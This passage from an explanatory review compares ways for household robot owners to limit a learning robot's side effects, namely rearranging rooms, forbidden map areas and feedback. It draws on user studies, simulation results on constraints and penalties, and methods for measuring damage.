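Of the three tools, rearranging has the most evidence of everyday use. The mower owners studied by Schneiders and colleagues and the vacuum owners interviewed by Zengin (2026) had changed their gardens and homes more than the survey asked of its respondents, often at greater expense, but mainly to keep the robot working. An owner who will raise a bed so a vacuum can fit under it might not go to the same trouble to protect a wall.

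Both studies also relied on small groups of people who had agreed to live with a robot, which leaves out those who gave up on one. Vaussard, Fink and colleagues found in *Lessons learned from robotic vacuum cleaners entering the home ecosystem* that people reject robots that don't fit their homes and habits. The people least willing to rearrange a room are also likely to stop using the robot, so interviews with current owners probably make rearranging look more acceptable than it is.

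Preparing a room for a robot can even benefit the robot's owner. *This unexpected benefit of owning a robot vacuum*, in Homes & Gardens, is by a product tester who was pleased that having to keep the floor clear for the robot ended a habit of leaving things lying around. In the formula for scoring changes, clearing the floor would have a negative cost for this person, so it would be worth doing even if it prevented no damage.

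There is less evidence on forbidden areas. The Australian consumer group CHOICE reports in *What your robot vacuum knows about you* that all but one of the 12 robot vacuums in its latest review map the home. The maps needed to mark forbidden areas are therefore common, but this does not show how many owners mark any. CHOICE also warns that features that give users more control can require them to share more information about themselves and their homes. Some owners may avoid maps for this reason and have to rely on closed doors and rolled-up rugs instead.

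Users may also restrict a robot to protect privacy. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes families who lived with a robot that moved around the home and reminded them of household routines. One father, who works from home with sensitive client information, put it into privacy mode during the day. He chose this restriction in daily life, whereas *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment* (2019) had participants imagine a privacy concern and close off a room. His restriction also applied only at certain times, which a permanent border on a map does not allow.

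The family study also shows that a restriction tied to a place can quickly become outdated. One family moved dinner to the patio for several nights, and the robot had difficulty giving its reminders about phone use during meals. A forbidden area around the dining table would not have covered the patio either.

It is hardest to judge how people would use feedback in everyday life. The robot in the family study made mistakes that a person could easily have corrected, such as reminding a boy about screen time while he was reading a book with a friend, or mistaking a daughter for her mother. But people at home do not watch a robot all the time. Four families lost some use of their robot because it failed to dock and its battery ran out unnoticed. People could also fail to notice a robot pushing a box over a rug, and a robot that treats silence as approval would then learn that this is safe.

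### Whether people prefer one tool to another

There appears to be no study in which people tried two or more of the tools on a learning robot and said which they preferred. Such a study would also have to measure the damage the robot caused, because workload ratings alone can favour a method that does little good, as they did in the robot-arm study of adaptive feedback selection.

Each existing user study compares versions of a single tool. The studies show that people find giving approval easier than giving demonstrations, that they would rather mark an area in augmented reality than on a map, and that many want to revise their rules after seeing the results. These findings can't be used to rank the tools against each other because the participants, tasks and rating scales differed between studies.

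The trust study by Hudspeth and colleagues comes closest to comparing changes to the room with restrictions on the robot. Participants protected a fragile object both by moving a table into a forbidden area and by drawing a forbidden area around the table. But the researchers were comparing ways of displaying and drawing the border, and did not ask participants which method of protection they preferred. The robot also did not learn from the participants. In the paper, "feedback" means the confirmation that people received from the robot or the screen.

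Even some studies of teaching use a robot that does not learn. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 60 people corrected a robot arm that they believed was learning from them in real time, but it followed a fixed series of movements. Everyone in a group therefore judged the same robot behaviour, which made the comparison fair. However, nobody saw their corrections take effect, and seeing a robot improve may be what makes people willing to keep correcting it.

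A more realistic teaching experiment is *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), in which care providers for older adults teach tasks to a pair of robot arms over three visits to the Georgia Tech Aware Home, a house built for research. The participants include doctors, nurses and therapists as well as relatives, friends and neighbours. The researchers measure usability, acceptance, trust, workload and whether people correctly predict how well the robot will perform. That last measure would be useful for side effects too, since an owner who overestimates what the robot has learned may uncover the rug too soon. But the participants teach only by demonstration, so the study cannot show whether they would have preferred to mark a forbidden area or move something.

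People's preferences may depend on how much control they feel they have, as well as on effort. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, point out that a highly autonomous robot can reduce a user's feeling of being in control. They asked people to rate this feeling for robots with four levels of autonomy, and to rank the robots for household tasks with different risks. Tools for limiting side effects also differ in how much control they give the user. Someone who rolls up a rug deals with the problem personally, while someone who gives feedback has to wait and see how the robot interprets it. An owner who wants control might accept the extra work of rolling up a rug, especially a valuable one.

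A comparison of the tools would need to last long enough for people to get tired of them. Answering questions is easy for an hour, and a sheet on the floor may start to annoy its owner only after a month. Studies this long are feasible. For *Domestic Robot Ecology* (2010), Sung, Grinter and Christensen gave Roombas to 30 households that had never owned a robotic appliance and visited each repeatedly over six months. Researchers could repeat this design with a learning robot and all three tools in each home, and record which tools people were still using at the last visit and how much damage the robot was still doing.

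## Choosing a tool and checking that it worked

No user study compares the tools, but in 2022 Saisubramanian and colleagues compared two of them, feedback and environment shaping, in simulation. Shaping performed much better, partly because the robots in this test lacked what they needed to use feedback.

### Feedback against environment shaping

The researchers reused the rooms with rugs and vases and the roads with potholes from their shaping experiments, and averaged the results over 100 trials. Their baseline was an unmodified robot following its task policy in the original surroundings.

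In the feedback condition, the robot followed its usual route while a simulated person approved or rejected its actions, giving up to 500 answers. The robot trained a model on these answers to predict which other actions the person would reject. It then disabled the rejected actions and planned again. If the new plan exceeded the robot's slack, the robot ignored the feedback and returned to its task policy.

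Feedback failed in both settings, but shaping prevented all the damage after at most five observed trajectories in box pushing and ten in driving with the full list of changes.

Feedback did slightly better in the 2021 version of the experiment, by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein. In box pushing, it reduced the damage somewhat if the robot generalised from the answers. Without generalising, the robot did no better than the untouched robot, because it could replace a rejected action with another that was just as bad. For example, if a person rejects the two pushes over the middle of the rug, a robot with a little slack can move the box one unit aside and dirty the edge instead. In driving, feedback was sometimes about as good as shaping when there were few cars, but a person had to oversee each car separately.

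Two parts of the set-up made it hard for feedback to succeed. The box-pushing robot's state included its position and whether it was pushing the box, but not the floor type, and the car's state included only its position. In box pushing, the slack was also 0, so the robot could not take even a slightly longer route, whatever it had learned. The table shows how much these two conditions matter in the rug room.

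| | Slack of 0 | Slack of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback to a robot that cannot recognise a rug | Rug gets dirty | Rug gets dirty |
| Feedback to a robot that can recognise a rug | Rug gets dirty | Rug stays clean |
| Owner covers the rug | Rug stays clean | Rug stays clean |

The box-pushing test covered only a robot that had no slack and could not recognise a rug. The cars had 25% slack but could not recognise a pothole. The robot in the earlier feedback experiments did learn from about 500 answers when its state included the floor type and it had enough slack.

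The robot in the comparison also used its feedback wastefully. Suppose a road has three potholes and a car has only enough slack to slow down for two. A car that plans with penalties would slow down for the two worst, but a car that works like the robot in the comparison would reject the whole plan and drive fast through all three. If every route does some damage, disabling all harmful actions leaves no route, so this kind of feedback cannot help.

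Shaping also overlaps with the other tools. Half the changes that the 2022 article lists for driving are speed limits, which forbid an action. For a single car, the scoring formula ranks a speed limit above filling a pothole, so some of the benefit there may come from forbidding an action. In box pushing, however, the successful change left the robot's route the same, so it was not a barrier that forced a detour.

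The numbers of trajectories and answers do not measure the user's effort either. In five runs of a 10-step route, the user has 50 actions to watch, but somebody then also has to lay a sheet or carry away a rug. The comparison is good evidence that shaping works even when the robot cannot recognise the cause of the damage or spare any time. It provides little evidence about a robot that can do both, because the researchers did not compare the tools under those conditions.

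### Forbidding or penalising

The comparison did not test forbidden areas as a separate tool. Recent research on constraints and penalties helps compare them with feedback, because a forbidden area is a constraint, while feedback usually produces a penalty that the robot weighs against other things.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that learn either a constraint or a penalty from an expert's demonstrations. In a version of its example with round numbers, one path has a reward of 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and another is safe and has a reward of 1. The expert takes the safe path. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe state explains this choice, because it lowers the value of the unsafe path to 0.5. If the rewards later change to 2.5 and 0.5, the unsafe path is worth 1 after the penalty,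 and the robot takes it. A constraint that rules out the unsafe state would still keep the robot on the safe path.

The same happened in four small simulated mazes. Learning a penalty took less data than learning constraints, and both methods worked in the maze where the robot had learned. The researchers then doubled the frequency of random moves and raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. The robot took unsafe routes with the penalties but stayed safe with the constraints. This test favours constraints, because a large enough reward outweighs a fixed penalty.

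A robot that uses slack is less exposed to this problem because it never adds the penalty to the task reward. But its route can still change when the room changes. If somebody moves a sofa and the detour round the rug grows to 15 steps, a robot with a slack of 4 will cross the rug again. If the rug were a forbidden area, the robot would still take the detour.

Carefully chosen penalties can work well. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), researchers searched for a suitable fixed penalty, which kept a simulated four-legged robot within its tilt limits. But the robot walked at only about 0.3 metres per second, compared with 0.6 for a method that adjusted the penalty during training. *CSPO* (2026) also warns that penalties often have to be large to enforce a limit, which can make a robot overly cautious. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints wherever a requirement is non-negotiable,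 but accepts penalties for soft preferences that have no clear threshold. By this standard, a user would protect an heirloom carpet with a forbidden area and use feedback for a few washable mats.

Constraints don't always carry over to new situations either. The guarantee by Yue and colleagues applies only to states that are unsafe in both the old and the new surroundings, so it does not protect a vase in a new place. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), a learned constraint also depends on how the robot moves. A heavy robot that brakes slowly has to turn away from a vase earlier than a light robot does, so a constraint learned with the light robot may leave the heavy one too small a margin. An outline that the owner draws around the vase avoids this problem only if it is wide enough for the robot being used.

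### A choice by cases

Saisubramanian and colleagues leave automatic switching between tools to future work, and there appears to be no tested procedure for choosing one. But each tool depends on assumptions that an owner can check.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the robot perceive the cause of the damage? | Feedback can work and may carry over to other rooms. | Mark the area or change the room. |
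| Can the robot avoid the damage within its slack? | All three tools can work. | Change the room. Feedback can only steer the robot towards milder damage. |
| Can the owner change the room? | Start with a cheap change that is easy to undo. | Use feedback or a forbidden area. |
| Does the cause stay in one place? | A forbidden area is enough. | Give feedback about the object, or give the object a fixed place. |
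| Does it matter how severe the damage is? | Give feedback that states the severity. | A forbidden area or simple approval is enough. |
| Will someone be there to watch? | Corrections need the fewest answers. | Mark the area or change the room beforehand. |

The owner can first rule out the tools that cannot work and then take whichever of the others needs the least effort.

The rug stays in place, and the robot can avoid it by taking four extra steps. If the owner accepts this delay, they can outline the rug on the map as a forbidden area, even if the robot cannot recognise rugs. Otherwise, they can cover the rug. Feedback is worth the effort only if the robot can tell rugs from bare floor, and mainly in a house with several rugs, especially if they differ in value.

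When the rug runs from wall to wall, forbidding it would leave the robot without a route, and feedback cannot help if the rug is equally delicate everywhere. At a penalty of 5 per step, the 10-step route does damage worth 50. Covering a strip one unit wide along the whole route costs 2 at the rates used in the simulations, so the score is 50 − 2 = 48. The simulated robot slips to the right about once per delivery, so it makes sense to cover a second strip on that side for another 2.

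The answer changes if the robot can wrap the box, as in one of Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations. Wrapping takes one step, so with a slack of 1 the robot can avoid damaging the carpet, and feedback can teach it when to wrap the box.

**If people often move the vase**, an outline on the map would soon be out of date. In the simulations, moving the vase to a corner counts as a loss of 1 and prevents a penalty of 5, so it is worth doing even before every run. But if the owner forgets even once, the vase could be in the robot's way. A permanent place on a shelf would be safer. If the vase has to stay on the floor and the robot can detect it, feedback is the best choice. In another simulation by Anand and Saisubramanian, the robot learned penalties from only two features, whether there was a vase and whether the floor was carpeted, so the penalties applied wherever the vase stood.

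The owner also has to make sure the robot connects the feedback with the vase. In a simulated test in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the robot had to avoid a laptop that stood next to a harmless cup. When the teacher corrected only the robot's motion, every model learned to avoid the area where the two objects had first stood. When the teacher moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right preference. An owner can get a similar benefit by giving feedback with the vase in several places.

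### Measuring the result

A robot can complete its task and still do a lot of damage. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) describes a household simulation in which every object has a health score, from 100 for undamaged to 0 for completely damaged. GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia, opened a microwave door in 92% of its runs but did so without damage in only 4%. In another task, it successfully moved an item from the counter to the microwave in 20% of runs, and none of those runs caused damage. But the average health in that task was only 29, so the damage must have happened in the failed runs. An owner should therefore count side effects in every run, including failed ones.

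It is best to count mild and severe effects separately, because a total penalty counts two dirty mats the same as one ruined carpet. Combining damage with task success in one score hides even more. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) scores recorded robot runs from 0 to 5. It gives 3 points to a run that completes the task on the first attempt but does severe harm, and the same score to a harmless run that gets three-quarters of the way.

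The counts mean more next to the two baselines that Saisubramanian and colleagues used in their feedback experiments, the untouched robot and the best possible policy. If P is the average penalty per run, the share of the avoidable damage that a tool has removed is

(P_untouched − P_now) / (P_untouched − P_best).

Suppose the robot has a penalty of 10 without the tool and 5 with it, while the best policy has a penalty of 4. The tool has removed 5/6 of the avoidable damage, although half the original damage remains. An owner can estimate the best policy's penalty by looking for the least damaging route that the slack allows. Changing the room can reduce the penalty below this baseline. In the carpeted room, even the best policy has a penalty of 50, but laying a runner can bring it close to 0.

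The owner should also record how long the task takes over the same runs, to check that the delay stays within the slack. Balaji and colleagues measured both safety and task completion with a real robot arm that shelved a cereal box and poured water near a laptop. Training on demonstrations that did little damage cut unsafe behaviour from 75% to 15% of runs, while task completion stayed about the same, at 75% compared with 70%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but the drop in unsafe behaviour is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

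Short tests are less reliable when damage is rare. After 20 runs without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 14%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. An owner might accept that risk for a washable mat, but an irreplaceable vase warrants longer testing before it goes back on the floor.

A camera and an AI model cannot yet do this checking alone. Navasardyan and colleagues tested eleven models on about 2,300 recordings of real robots. Claude Opus 5.5, the best overall, correctly classified more than 93% of the harmless recordings but only 34.1% of those with severe harm. Someone who checks only successful runs would still face this problem, because 38.9% of those runs involved harm, a repeated attempt or both.

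People comparing pairs of recordings also sometimes overlooked brief harmful events, so it helps to check for each kind of damage separately. *RoboPRO* (2026) measures changes to objects outside the robot's task. An owner can do much the same by photographing the room before and after a run.

### Testing again after the room changes

A robot that passes these tests may only have learned one arrangement of the room. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, corrections could fix a robot's behaviour immediately, but later changes to its surroundings exposed new mistakes. The owner should repeat the test after moving furniture, and preferably make some changes on purpose while nothing valuable is at risk. For example, the owner could put an old towel where the rug used to be, or a chair on the usual detour, to see whether the robot has learned about rugs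 or only about one route.

If damage continues or returns, the way the robot behaves often points to the cause.

| What the owner sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The robot repeats its mistake after many consistent answers, or slows down everywhere. | It cannot perceive the cause. | Mark the area or change the room. |
| It predicts a high penalty for the rug but still crosses it. | The detour exceeds the slack. | Allow more slack or cover the rug. |
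| It leaves its old route and does the same damage nearby. | It has not generalised from the feedback. | Give feedback on the new route as well. |
| It crosses an heirloom carpet to spare a washable mat. | It has learned the same penalty for both. | State the severity, or forbid the carpet. |
| It avoids the place where the vase used to stand. | It has learned a position, or the map is out of date. | Teach it with the vase in several places, or redraw the border. |
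| It dirties one edge of a marked rug. | The border is out of place. | Realign the map or draw a larger area. |
| It reports that it has no route. | The forbidden areas close off the goal. | Remove a border and protect the floor instead. |
| It does damage beside a protective cover. | It has slipped or changed its route. | Cover a wider area. |

Some robots cannot display their predicted penalties, which makes it hard for the owner to tell a missing feature from too little slack. Either problem makes a robot keep crossing the rug after plenty of feedback, and both were present in the 2022 box-pushing comparison. The owner can check which problem it is by raising the slack to 4 for a few runs. If the robot now goes round the rug, the feedback worked and the owner only has to decide whether the delay is acceptable. If it still crosses the rug, more slack will not help, and the owner can stop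 answering questions and cover the rug.
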